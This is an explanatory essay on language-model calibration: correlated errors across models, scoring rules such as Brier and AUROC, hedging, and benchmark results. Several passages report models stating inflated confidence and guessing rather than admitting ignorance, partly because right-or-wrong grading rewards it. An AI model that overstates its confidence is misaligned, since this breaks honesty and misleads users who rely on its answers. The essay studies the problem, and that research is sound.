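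The correlation may be higher still for predictions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. By Kohli's formula, the three models count as about 1.2 independent votes. The paper compares this correlation with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research on other questions. The choice of questions matters because any group's errors will look alike on a set with many outcomes that surprised everybody.

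Choosing models from different families does little to stop them from accepting the same false claims. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) paired 15 models and measured how often both models in a pair accepted the same false claim. They used a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the share rose slightly.

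Their formula explains why. If two models each accept a fraction p of false claims and their errors have correlation r, the fraction that both accept is:

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

If two models each get 20% of questions wrong and the correlation between their errors is 0.36, both are wrong on 9.8% of questions. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that to 8.2%, while halving each model's error rate to 10% and leaving the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2%. A more accurate pair of models is therefore a better choice here than a more varied one.

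Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that needs no answer key. The user asks each model about a claim and, separately, about its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. A model that answers yes to both has contradicted itself, so one of its answers must be wrong. But a model that answers both questions wrongly is also consistent, so passing the check does little to show that its answers are correct.

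### Five models and 1,000 claims

Models also often disagree with one another. Jordanov (*Beyond Benchmarks*, 2026) gave five systems 1,000 claims that users had submitted to Lenz, the fact-checking company Jordanov runs. Each system had to label every claim true, mostly true, misleading or false. On 672 claims, at least one system disagreed with the majority or there was no majority.

The archived record of *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) lists the five systems as GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro with web search, and Sonar Pro. Only one label can be right for each claim, so the 672 splits imply at least 672 errors among the 5,000 verdicts, or 13%. The true number could be much higher, because several systems may be wrong on a split claim and all five may be wrong on one where they agree.

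The labels create some of the disagreement. In *Disagreement among frontier LLMs on real-world fact-checks*, an online discussion of the study, the software developer Simon Willison cited the claim that all almonds are grown in California. Four systems labelled it false and Claude labelled it misleading. The instructions allowed no explanation, so the answers could not show that the systems agreed about the almonds and differed only about the label. Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova (2026) published a revised version of the study in August with a five-point scale, and Lenz now reports disagreement on 63% of claims. Both figures count a difference between neighbouring labels as much as one between true and false, so they overstate how often readers would find a real contradiction.

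Models can disagree on two-thirds of claims and still share most of their errors. Kohli's nine models also split on 681 of 1,000 items, yet they counted for only about two independent votes. Models' independence depends on how often they are wrong on the same items, which the overall rate of disagreement doesn't measure.

### Looking for outside sources

A chatbot with web search can find pages that other people wrote from their own evidence. These may be more independent than answers from another run or another model, and the reader can open them. But many web pages are like Goldman's rumours, repeating a claim without separate evidence for it. Five news sites that rewrite one press release count as one source, and a chatbot-generated page may repeat the error the reader wants to check for. It helps to check what each page relies on, such as its own measurements, documents or interviews.

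A model that searches the web must also choose and interpret the pages. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had already judged. Reasoning and web search were not enough to make the models reliable, and they needed a selected body of evidence. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* also calls a curated database the most promising approach, but notes that the research it summarises relies on PolitiFact alone. A model that finds PolitiFact's verdict and repeats it will score well on such a test. That model is a blind follower in Goldman's sense, so a reader who has already seen the verdict learns nothing from its agreement.

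### What readers do with several answers

Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, tested whether people benefit from seeing a model's inconsistencies. They gave 252 participants one, two or three machine-written passages that answered the same question, some of which conflicted. When the passages were inconsistent, participants thought the AI was less capable but understood the information better. Their understanding improved more with two passages than with three. This may be because a conflict prompts people to read more carefully, while a third passage mostly adds to the amount they have to read. Understanding the passages is not the same as relying on them appropriately, however, since a person can understand two conflicting answers and still follow the wrong one.

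*The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025) tested the effect of showing people ten answers at once. Each of the 19 participants, nearly all graduate students, considered one question with a single GPT-4 answer, with ten answers, and with ten answers in which colours marked similar passages. Questionnaire responses showed no significant effect on trust, mental workload or how human the system seemed, but a study this small could easily miss one.

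In interviews, several participants took agreement among answers as a sign of accuracy. One said that if the main answer was always the same, "I wouldn't even check Google." Another saw conflicting answers and concluded that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". But a participant who had asked about the inventor of the light bulb thought the varied answers made the model look more knowledgeable.

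Swoopes and colleagues ask what would happen if the wrong answer appeared more often than the right one, and their own material contains an example. One riddle asks which of three unrelated women has an elder brother. Keira is the oldest child in her family and has a brother, Clarissa is the youngest in hers and has a brother, and Olive is the youngest in hers and has a sister. The answer is Clarissa, but eight of the ten replies in one set began by naming Keira.

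Some of those eight then contradicted themselves. The replies split eight to two when grouped by their opening claims, which gives an entropy of 0.50, lower than that for the mostly correct replies about the Eiffel Tower. When the replies are grouped by where their reasoning ends, four favour Keira, four favour Clarissa and two imply that nobody has an elder brother, which gives an entropy of 1.05. A reader who counts opening sentences will choose Keira, but comparing the reasons rules her out, because the oldest child in a family has no elder brother.

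## What calibrated confidence means and how it is scored

Comparing several replies takes time, so a user might instead ask the model for the probability that its answer is right. Suppose the model writes 80%. Checking whether 80% was the correct number requires a large set of answers, because a single answer can only be right or wrong. If the model gave 80% to 500 answers, about 400 should be right.

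Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, write the condition for perfect calibration as:

P(the answer is right, given a confidence of t) = t

This must hold for every value of t, so answers given 30% confidence must be right 30% of the time too. Calibration is separate from accuracy. A model that gets 30% of questions right and states 30% confidence in every answer is calibrated, even though most of its answers are wrong. A model that gets 95% right but always states 100% confidence is not calibrated.

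### Where the number comes from

The definition applies to any number between 0 and 1 given with an answer, and researchers get such numbers from a language model in several ways.

One way to measure a language model's confidence in an answer is to multiply the probabilities it gave to each token. Long answers then get low scores whether they are right or wrong. Ten tokens at 0.9 each, for example, give 0.9^10, or about 0.35. Researchers often correct for length by taking the nth root for an answer of n tokens, which brings this example back to 0.9. Different wordings of the same answer also split the probability, so each wording can get a low score even if the model always gives that answer.

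Researchers with access to a model's internals can train a *probe*, a small classifier that takes as input the numbers the network computes while it processes text. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, built probes for models that forecast news events. For one set of probes, they ran each model three times on 3,945 questions and labelled every reply right or wrong. The simplest kind of probe averages the network's internal numbers over all the tokens, multiplies each average by a weight and adds up the results. Training adjusts these weights, but not the language model, until a high total goes with right answers. Because a probe is trained on labelled answers, its confidence estimates should be close to calibrated on similar questions, but may not be on questions of a different kind.

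Stated confidence needs no special access, since the model writes the number as text. That number need not match the probabilities behind the answer. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers told a model that a coin lands heads 70% of the time. The model could repeat the 70%, but its token probabilities for heads and tails did not match it.

The agreement between repeated answers, described above, can also serve as a confidence figure. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compares it with token probabilities, stated numbers and confidence expressed in words. These figures can disagree about the same answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated confidence is not, or the reverse. A claim that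 a model "is calibrated" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which figure. Someone using a chatbot usually sees only the text, so they need the stated number to be right.

### Three speakers with the same answers

Suppose two people, A and B, give the same 100 answers, and 60 are right. A states 60% confidence in every answer. B states 90% confidence in 60 of the answers, 54 of them right, and 15% in the other 40, 6 of them right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but B is far more useful because a reader can see which answers to check.

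Speakers A and B differ in *discrimination*, how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. B says "90%" on 54 of the 60 right answers and 6 of the 40 wrong ones, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.15, or 6. A says "60%" on every answer, so the ratio is 1. A's number still supplies the prior, but it can't help a listener tell one answer from another.

Speaker C gives the same answers and sorts them into the same two groups as B, but is overconfident on both, saying "100%" on the first group and "50%" on the second.

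| | Speaker A | Speaker B | Speaker C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence on 60 answers (54 right) | 60% | 90% | 100% |
| Confidence on 40 answers (6 right) | 60% | 15% | 50% |
| Expected calibration error (0 is best) | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Brier score (0 is best) | 0.24 | 0.105 | 0.16 |
| AUROC (1 is best) | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.875 |

### Expected calibration error

To calculate the *expected calibration error* (ECE), researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, for example 0–10%, 10–20% and so on. In each bin they compare the average confidence with the share of right answers. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

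ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share right in bin − average confidence in bin|

For Speaker C, this is 0.6 × |0.9 − 1.0| + 0.4 × |0.15 − 0.5| = 0.06 + 0.14 = 0.20.

ECE doesn't show whether a speaker is too sure or not sure enough, so researchers often also report the average confidence minus the accuracy. For C, this is 80% − 60%, or 20 points of overconfidence. This figure is incomplete too, because overconfidence on some answers can cancel out underconfidence on others.

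The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a model states 91% confidence in each of 100 answers and gets 99 right, then states 99% confidence in each of another 100 and gets 91 right. In a single bin from 90% to 100%, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 95%, so the ECE is 0. With a separate bin for each confidence level, the ECE is 0.08. Stated confidence is especially sensitive to the choice of bins because models favour a few round numbers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on a standard set of exam questions and found that the model mostly stated values such as 90, 95 and 100. Changing from 10 bins to 20 shifted the ECE by up to about 13% of its value.

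### The Brier score and honesty

The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (p − y)²

Speaker A's score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Speaker B's 54 right answers at 90% add 0.01 each, and the 6 wrong ones add 0.81 each. The 6 right answers at 15% add 0.7225 each, and the 34 wrong ones add 0.0225 each. The total over 100 answers is 10.5, so Speaker B's score is 0.105.

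The squaring is what rewards an honest report. Suppose a speaker believes that an answer has a probability q of being right but reports r. The speaker expects a penalty of (1 − r)² with probability q and r² with probability 1 − q, which comes to:

q × (1 − r)² + (1 − q) × r² = (r − q)² + q × (1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on r, and the term before it is smallest when r = q. Someone who is 70% confident therefore expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying 70%, 0.25 for saying 50% and 0.30 for saying 100%. Without the squaring, the expected penalties for saying 70% and 100% would be 0.42 and 0.30, so exaggerating would lower the expected penalty. Statisticians call a score a *proper scoring rule* if honest reporting gives the best expected result.

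This incentive affects a model only if its developers train it on the score. If they reward only right answers, a confident wrong answer gets the same reward as a cautious wrong answer. Sarfati and colleagues describe a method by Damani and colleagues that adds a Brier-based reward to the usual reward for right answers.

Under this formula, a calibrated speaker's Brier score is the average of q × (1 − q), which is largest when q is 50% and falls to 0 as q approaches 0% or 100%. In the table, B's score is lower than A's because B's numbers are further from 50%. C has the same groups as B, but miscalibration adds 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.35² = 0.055 to C's score. That score is still better than A's, so a poorly calibrated speaker can have a better Brier score than a perfectly calibrated one.

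A low score doesn't show that a speaker knows much, either. Someone who guesses at random on questions with four options and states 25% confidence in each answer scores 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this figure as the baseline for its test of stated confidence. Speaker A would score worse than the baseline despite being right more than twice as often as the guesser. The score rates each speaker's confidence in their own answers, and a guess with a 75% chance of being wrong is easier to predict than an answer with a 60% chance of being right. Comparisons of models by Brier score should therefore include their accuracy as well.

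### AUROC

AUROC measures discrimination alone. Sarfati and colleagues explain it as a bet: draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets that win, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(right answer has higher confidence) + ½ × P(both have the same confidence)

Speaker B's 60 right and 40 wrong answers form 2,400 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 54 × 34 = 1,836 of them, and 528 are ties, which count as half. B's AUROC is therefore (1,836 + 264) ÷ 2,400 = 0.875. Speaker A's pairs are all ties, so A's AUROC is 0.5. Speaker C has the same AUROC as B because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values.

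Researchers disagree about whether calibration or discrimination deserves more attention. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful in practice because it doesn't test whether confidence scores match actual accuracy. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, want researchers to prioritize discrimination because good calibration can hide a model's inability to tell which of its answers are wrong.

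Miscalibration is the easier problem to fix if a developer has enough checked answers. The developer could find that C's "100%" answers are right 90% of the time and its "50%" answers 15% of the time, then turn C into Speaker B by replacing the numbers accordingly. No replacement can turn A into B, because A gives every answer the same number. But someone using a chatbot rarely has the checked answers needed to correct miscalibration, so misleading numbers will still mislead them. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports both measures and notes that uninformative predictions can have an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5.

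### Refusing and hedging

A model can also refuse to answer when it is in doubt. How well this works depends on discrimination. If Speaker B refuses whenever their confidence is below 50%, they give 6 wrong answers instead of 40, but they also lose 6 right ones. With any such cutoff, Speaker A would answer either every question or none.

Yona, Geva and Matias simulated a case between these extremes, a well-calibrated model that was wrong on 25% of questions and had an AUROC of 0.71. To cut wrong answers to 5% of questions, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it was negligible only at 0.95 or above. The exact figures depend on how they generated the confidence scores, but a model with mediocre discrimination will still lose many right answers.

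Refusals also complicate the scoring. A model that refuses the hardest questions will look better calibrated if researchers leave those questions out. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant and colleagues instead replaced each refusal with a random answer at 25% confidence. This treats a refusal as an admission of ignorance, though the model may have refused for another reason. Most refusals in their test came on questions about the exact words of well-known books, and most of those refusals were about copyright.

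Hedges such as "probably" or "I think" express doubt, but a researcher must turn them into numbers before calculating any of these scores. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, define the *decisiveness* of a claim as the probability a reader would assign to it from the wording alone. Since people interpret "probably" differently, the same reply can be well calibrated for one reader and overconfident for another. If a model adds "I may be mistaken" to every reply, the reader can't tell which replies are more likely to be wrong, as with Speaker A, or even how often the model is wrong overall.

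### Calibration depends on the questions

Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to every answer, and is right on 95% of easy questions and 65% of hard ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, it is right 80% of the time and perfectly calibrated. If four-fifths of the questions are hard, the same model is right only 71% of the time and is overconfident. The calibration of real models also depends on the questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found them generally overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test and underconfident on science trivia.

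Even with equal numbers of easy and hard questions, the model in this example is miscalibrated on each kind. The statistician Philip Dawid's *On Individual Risk* (2014) illustrates the problem with a place where it rains every other day. A forecaster who always says "50%" is calibrated over the year but not on odd days, when it always rains. Dawid's strictest test therefore checks calibration on every group of days that someone could pick out in advance from the forecaster's information, such as Tuesdays that follow two wet days. Two forecasters who use the same information and both pass this test must, in the long run, give nearly identical forecasts.

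No imperfect forecaster can be calibrated on every group. The philosopher Lily Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, proves this by defining a group that contains only the forecaster's errors. Speaker B's six wrong answers at 90% form such a group. This group is no use to a reader, because nobody could have picked out those six without knowing which answers were wrong. Groups based on subject, difficulty or date can be useful, because a reader can often see these before relying on the answer.

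### What "80%" means for one answer

A freelancer asks a chatbot when a Portuguese tax payment is due. The chatbot gives a date and a confidence of 80%. Suppose, as an invented example, that somebody has checked many earlier answers to which the same model gave 80%:

| Earlier answers given 80% | Number checked | Share right | Margin of error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All subjects | 10,000 | 80% | ±1 point |
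| Tax | 500 | 70% | ±4 points |
| Portuguese tax | 20 | 55% | ±22 points |

The new answer belongs to all three groups, and each gives a different probability. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*, a term from Hans Reichenbach. The narrowest group matches the question most closely but contains too few answers to give a precise figure. Narrowing it further by details such as the type of payment and the year would eventually leave only the new answer.

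*On Individual Risk* considers when a group's rate can serve as the estimate for a single case. One condition is that the person judging knows nothing that distinguishes this case from the others in the group. Dawid imagines a student, Karl, who is about to take a statistics exam. One could reasonably estimate his risk of failing from his failure rate in other exams, or from other students' failure rate in statistics. Someone who learns that Karl is unusually bright can no longer use the other students' rate. Similarly, the freelancer knows that the question is about tax, so the 80% for all subjects no longer applies, and a reasonable estimate is near 70% or a little lower.

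Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that the reference class problem isn't really a problem. In his view, a probability is the output of a particular prediction method, with no single true probability to match, and people should choose a method that is calibrated on the sets of cases they care about. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) similarly notes that nobody can measure an individual probability, although data on a large group can prove a forecasting model wrong. Even if there is no true number to find, the freelancer still needs to know how well calibrated the model is on tax questions. That information is hard to find. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at the public reports for nine recent models and found no calibration results.

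With calibrated confidence, a reader can predict how many answers will be right but not which ones, so Höltgen points out that calibration is useful when the reader cares equally about all of them. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 80% confidence, 90 about trivia and 10 about drug doses. If 10 of the trivia answers and all 10 of the doses are wrong, the model is still perfectly calibrated on the whole set. A reader who wants to rely on the stated confidence for doses needs evidence that the model is calibrated on doses.

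The freelancer can treat "80%" as a starting estimate if the model has a good record on similar questions, and should adjust it for anything that sets this question apart, such as a recent change in the law. Höltgen argues that good calibration in the past gives at least some reason to trust a single prediction, but recommends more caution when a decision is serious and there won't be many others like it to balance out a mistake. Since a wrong date could lead to a tax fine, the freelancer has good reason to check it on the tax authority's website even if the 80% is well founded.

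### Wording that matches the model's own consistency

A different standard compares the wording of an answer with the model's own behaviour, without asking whether the answer is right. Under *faithful uncertainty*, a model should sound sure only when it would give the same answer again, and should hedge when it might well give a conflicting one. Yona, Aharoni and Geva score each reply as follows:

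faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − intrinsic confidence|

The average covers all the claims in the reply. The *intrinsic confidence* in a claim is the share of new answers that don't contradict it when the model answers the same question 20 more times.

In the earlier example about the Eiffel Tower, seven of ten replies gave 1889 as the opening year, so the intrinsic confidence in 1889 was 0.7. If a reader takes "It opened in 1889" as 98% certain, that sentence scores 1 − (0.98 − 0.7) = 0.72. "It probably opened in 1889" scores the maximum of 1 if the reader takes it as 70% certain.

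A model that always sounds certain can get a high average score if the questions are easy enough that it rarely changes its answer. Yona, Aharoni and Geva therefore also average the scores across ten equal bands of intrinsic confidence, so that uncertain cases count as much as certain ones. A model that always sounds certain scores only about 0.5 on this measure.

*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) calls the same property "faithful calibration". The name is confusing, because a model can be faithful or calibrated without being both. If it answers "1887" all ten times, a flat statement that the tower opened in 1887 is faithful but wrong. A model that behaves like Speaker A and says "60%" every time is calibrated, but it isn't faithful if it would repeat some of its answers every time and change others on almost every run.

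Yona, Geva and Matias see faithful uncertainty as the more achievable goal because the model's words only have to match its own state, not the outside world. They also prefer it because it applies to individual answers, whereas calibration applies only to a set of answers. They accept that some confident errors would remain, and call them "honest mistakes".

How useful a faithful hedge is to a reader depends on how well the model's consistency predicts whether its answers are right. In Ding's study, agreement between GPT-4.1's replies to science questions was only a weak sign that they were right. If the model had said "I'm sure" whenever at least 80% of its replies agreed, it would have been largely faithful, but readers who believed it would still have been wrong almost half the time.

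## Whether models' stated confidence matches their accuracy

Researchers can check a model's stated confidence by asking it many questions with known answers. In most such tests, stated confidence is somewhat related to accuracy but too high on average, and the size of the error depends on the model and the questions.

Two early studies, by Kadavath and colleagues and by Lin and colleagues (both 2022), found that language models could give calibrated confidence with suitable prompting or training. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that models trained on human preferences could state confidence that was better calibrated than their token probabilities, although Cacioli notes that the stated confidence was still too high when the researchers simply asked for it. Preference training also seemed to make the token probabilities less well calibrated. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum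 and colleagues, 2025) reprints an OpenAI chart showing that GPT-4's token probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

### Hard questions and easy ones

Michael and colleagues gave six sets of questions to 11 models released in 2024 and 2025. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which made it harder to choose a convenient analysis later. On multiple-choice questions, each model gave a probability for every option, and the researchers took the highest as its confidence. Across all the sets, average confidence was 88% and the models were right 79% of the time.

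The nine-point gap is an average of very different results. The models were overconfident on the law school logic puzzles, where they were right on only 58.6% of questions. On science trivia and reading comprehension, every model except the smallest was underconfident. The logic result comes from just 86 of 230 questions, because Michael and colleagues kept only those that every model had answered in a usable form.

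Psychologists found the same pattern in people in the 1970s and call it the *hard-easy effect*. To study it with one kind of question, Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval. The model learns a person's sex and the age they have already reached, guesses their age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the actual probability for any guess. The averages for the hardest and easiest versions were:

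| Margin allowed | Stated confidence | Actual probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

The actual probability rose by 82 points between the two versions, but stated confidence rose by only 46. A model whose confidence changes little more than half as much as its accuracy will be overconfident when its accuracy is low and underconfident when it is high, even if it has no general tendency to exaggerate.

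Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, were much better calibrated on LifeEval. Their expected calibration error averaged 0.037, compared with 0.150 for ordinary chat models, and their confidence correlated more strongly with the actual probability (0.94 against 0.48). They were hardly any better at guessing lifespans (54.2% against 52.8%, where perfect guesses would have averaged 56.8%), so almost all of the difference was in their confidence. The worst calibrated model was Claude Haiku 3, an older chat model from Anthropic, which was 79.8% confident on average and right 53.0% of the time. Several of the chat models were also smaller or older than the reasoning models, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the reasoning.

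LifeEval also makes it unusually easy to judge how hard a question is, because guessing within one year is obviously harder than guessing within 20. A question about a minor politician's birthday, by contrast, may contain no sign that the model never learned the answer.

### A test with unanswerable questions

In July 2026, ffrench-Constant and colleagues published results for 15 newer models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They wrote 200 new questions and kept them private, so that no model could have seen them in training. A quarter were about moving objects, a quarter required exact calculations and a quarter asked for particular words in well-known books. The rest were practically unanswerable, such as one asking the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Each model answered every question three times.

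Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing at 25% confidence, which scores 0.1875. A model can score worse than random guessing and still be right much more often. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last at 0.367. With 50% confidence in every answer, it would have scored 0.25 regardless of how many were right.

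Part of a good Brier score comes from accuracy alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right on 82.7% of questions, so it would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence in every answer. Its actual score of 0.103 is clearly better, so its stated confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

However, the four-option format probably makes the models look better calibrated than they are on ordinary questions. With four options, a model that doesn't know the answer can state 25% confidence, and the stronger models mostly did so on the unanswerable questions. They were even slightly underconfident there, because more than a quarter of their guesses were right. A person who asks a chatbot an ordinary question supplies no options, so a wild guess is almost always wrong and the format doesn't suggest a confidence level for it.

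One human volunteer took the same test, with internet access and one minute per question, and scored 0.105. That is level with the best models, but another volunteer might have done much better or worse. ffrench-Constant and colleagues report the volunteer's overall accuracy as 70.5%, but their figures for the four equal categories average 66%.

GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 on its low reasoning setting to 0.117 on standard, but was slightly worse on high, at 0.121. A later release date did not guarantee a good score, since Flash-Lite, which scored poorly, was among Google's newest models in the test.

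Today's leading models are newer than any in these two studies and may be better calibrated. The old pattern has persisted in small open models. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) had three such models, from the Qwen3, Gemma 4 and OLMo 3 families, answer a large set of maths questions ten times each. The models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their replies, and their stated confidence clustered at a few high values whether the answer was right or wrong.

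### Hedges that nobody asked for

Most people never ask a chatbot to state its confidence as a percentage, so they see only the doubt it expresses unprompted. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested whether five open models express such doubt, using 142 factual questions. They asked each question in full and again with a necessary detail missing. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

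The models hedged, with phrases such as "I think" or "might", in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. As a way to tell right answers from wrong ones, hedging had an AUROC of only 0.56. Right answers were about 1.2 times as likely as wrong ones to lack a hedge (88.9% against 75.3%), so the absence of a hedge is very weak evidence that an answer is right. A hedge was more informative, because 64.0% of the hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of the others.

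When the detail was missing, the models asked for it or declined to answer about a third of the time. Otherwise they answered as if the question were complete, and 52.0% of those answers were wrong, compared with 39.1% when they had the full question. The models hedged in 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

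Sadi and colleagues told the models to answer "accurately and concisely" and set their reasoning as low as possible, and both choices may have suppressed hedges. The share of wrong answers without a hedge also differed between models, from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 80.9% for its predecessor, Gemma 3 27B.

### Telling the wrong answers from the right ones

Yona, Geva and Matias argue that models have become more accurate on factual questions mainly by learning more facts, and much less by getting better at recognising which facts they lack. On this view, the main limit is models' ability to distinguish what they know from what they don't, which is called discrimination.

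In the simulation described above, cutting errors from 25% of questions to 5% meant withholding 52% of the right answers. For every 100 questions, the model withheld 39 of its 75 right answers and 20 of its 25 wrong ones. It answered the remaining 41 questions and was still wrong on about one in eight of them.

The simulated model's AUROC of 0.71 is realistic, since the published results that Yona, Geva and Matias collected mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. GPT-4 scored 0.79 at best on medical questions, and GPT-4o mini scored 0.68 to 0.72 on biographies. These figures cover several kinds of confidence, including the agreement between repeated answers, and the models are now old. AUROC also depends on the test, since any model will score higher on a mixture of very easy and very hard questions.

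They also conjecture that models may often lack the information needed to separate true answers from false ones. As evidence, they cite probes for truthfulness that work on one kind of question and fail on another, and an experiment in which researchers trained models to confess their misbehaviour. The models learned to confess to deliberate violations, but the training did not carry over to factual errors.

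In Cacioli's experiments with Gemma 3 4B, by contrast, stated confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. On 1,000 trivia questions, the model gave near-maximum confidence 97.7% of the time, and the AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.554, little better than chance. A probe that read the model's internal numbers reached 0.837 on the same questions, so the model contained a good deal of information about its errors that its stated confidence did not reflect.

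Training could bring some of this information into the model's stated confidence. Cacioli used the 2,000 repeated questions described earlier to train the model to state high confidence where most of its ten answers were right and low confidence where most were wrong. Its AUROC on new trivia questions rose to 0.774. The confidence it stated was now almost always either "95%" or "5%". The answers it marked 95% were right 77.1% of the time, and those it marked 5% were right 22.3% of the time. The two numbers were badly calibrated but useful, with a likelihood ratio of about 3.4 for "95%". After the training, the model's accuracy on trivia fell from 57.2% to 49.7%.

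Cacioli got this result on a second attempt, after the preregistered version failed. It comes from one small model and needs repeating, but it suggests that poor discrimination in stated confidence is partly a failure of reporting, which developers can fix. It weakens the practical argument much less, because even the probe's 0.837 is within the range that Yona, Geva and Matias describe, where refusing to answer still loses many right answers.

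They acknowledge that better probes might yet find a reliable signal of truth inside models. They reply that such a signal would have to exist for the whole long tail of obscure facts, which they doubt. That is a guess about future methods. For now, no method they found comes near the 0.95 at which refusing would have little downside.

The high correlation for reasoning models on LifeEval is also weak evidence against these findings, because it shows that those models can estimate how hard a question is, which is easier than detecting that a particular answer is wrong.

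### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, trace confident errors to the way developers train and grade models. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text and is penalized for giving the actual text a low probability. They argue that this stage tends to produce calibrated token probabilities, because if the model's probabilities for a large group of statements were all too high or too low, scaling them would reduce the penalty.

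Pretraining also produces errors. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. Kalai and colleagues predict that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the usual grading discourages it. Under right-or-wrong marking, an answer with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, and "I don't know" earns 0. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks marked answers this way. The tenth gave at most partial credit for admitting ignorance. A later version of the work appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

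"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t ÷ (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns one point, and declining to answer earns zero. At a threshold of 90%, the deduction is nine points. An answer with a 95% chance of being right then earns 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points on average, and one with an 80% chance loses 1 point, so the model should answer in the first case and decline in the second.

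Sadi and colleagues' models answered most of the incomplete questions, which fits this account. But the account is a better explanation of guessing than of inflated confidence, because this kind of grading ignores the confidence a model states.

Wang and colleagues effectively tested this by training Qwen3-8B, which was already overconfident, further on maths with a reward only for right answers. Its calibration error fell from 0.344 to 0.315 on maths and rose from 0.469 to 0.515 on other subjects. The overconfidence stayed roughly the same, so something other than this reward must have caused it. Michael and colleagues suggest that people who rate replies prefer confident ones, and Yona, Geva and Matias point out that models learn from internet text, which rarely expresses doubt. Both explanations are plausible, and the OpenAI chart is consistent with the first.

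### What happens inside the model

A model might compute its confidence only when asked for it, or compute it while answering and retrieve it later. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which happens by interfering with Gemma 3 27B as it rated its own answers to trivia questions. They work for Google DeepMind, which makes the model.

A language model stores internal numbers at every token and uses them when it processes later tokens. Kumaran and colleagues focused on the numbers stored at the line break just after the answer, before any request for a rating. In one experiment, they copied these numbers from a question where the model had been unsure to the same point in a question where it had been sure. The stated confidence fell, although the text of the question and answer had not changed. The reverse swap raised it.

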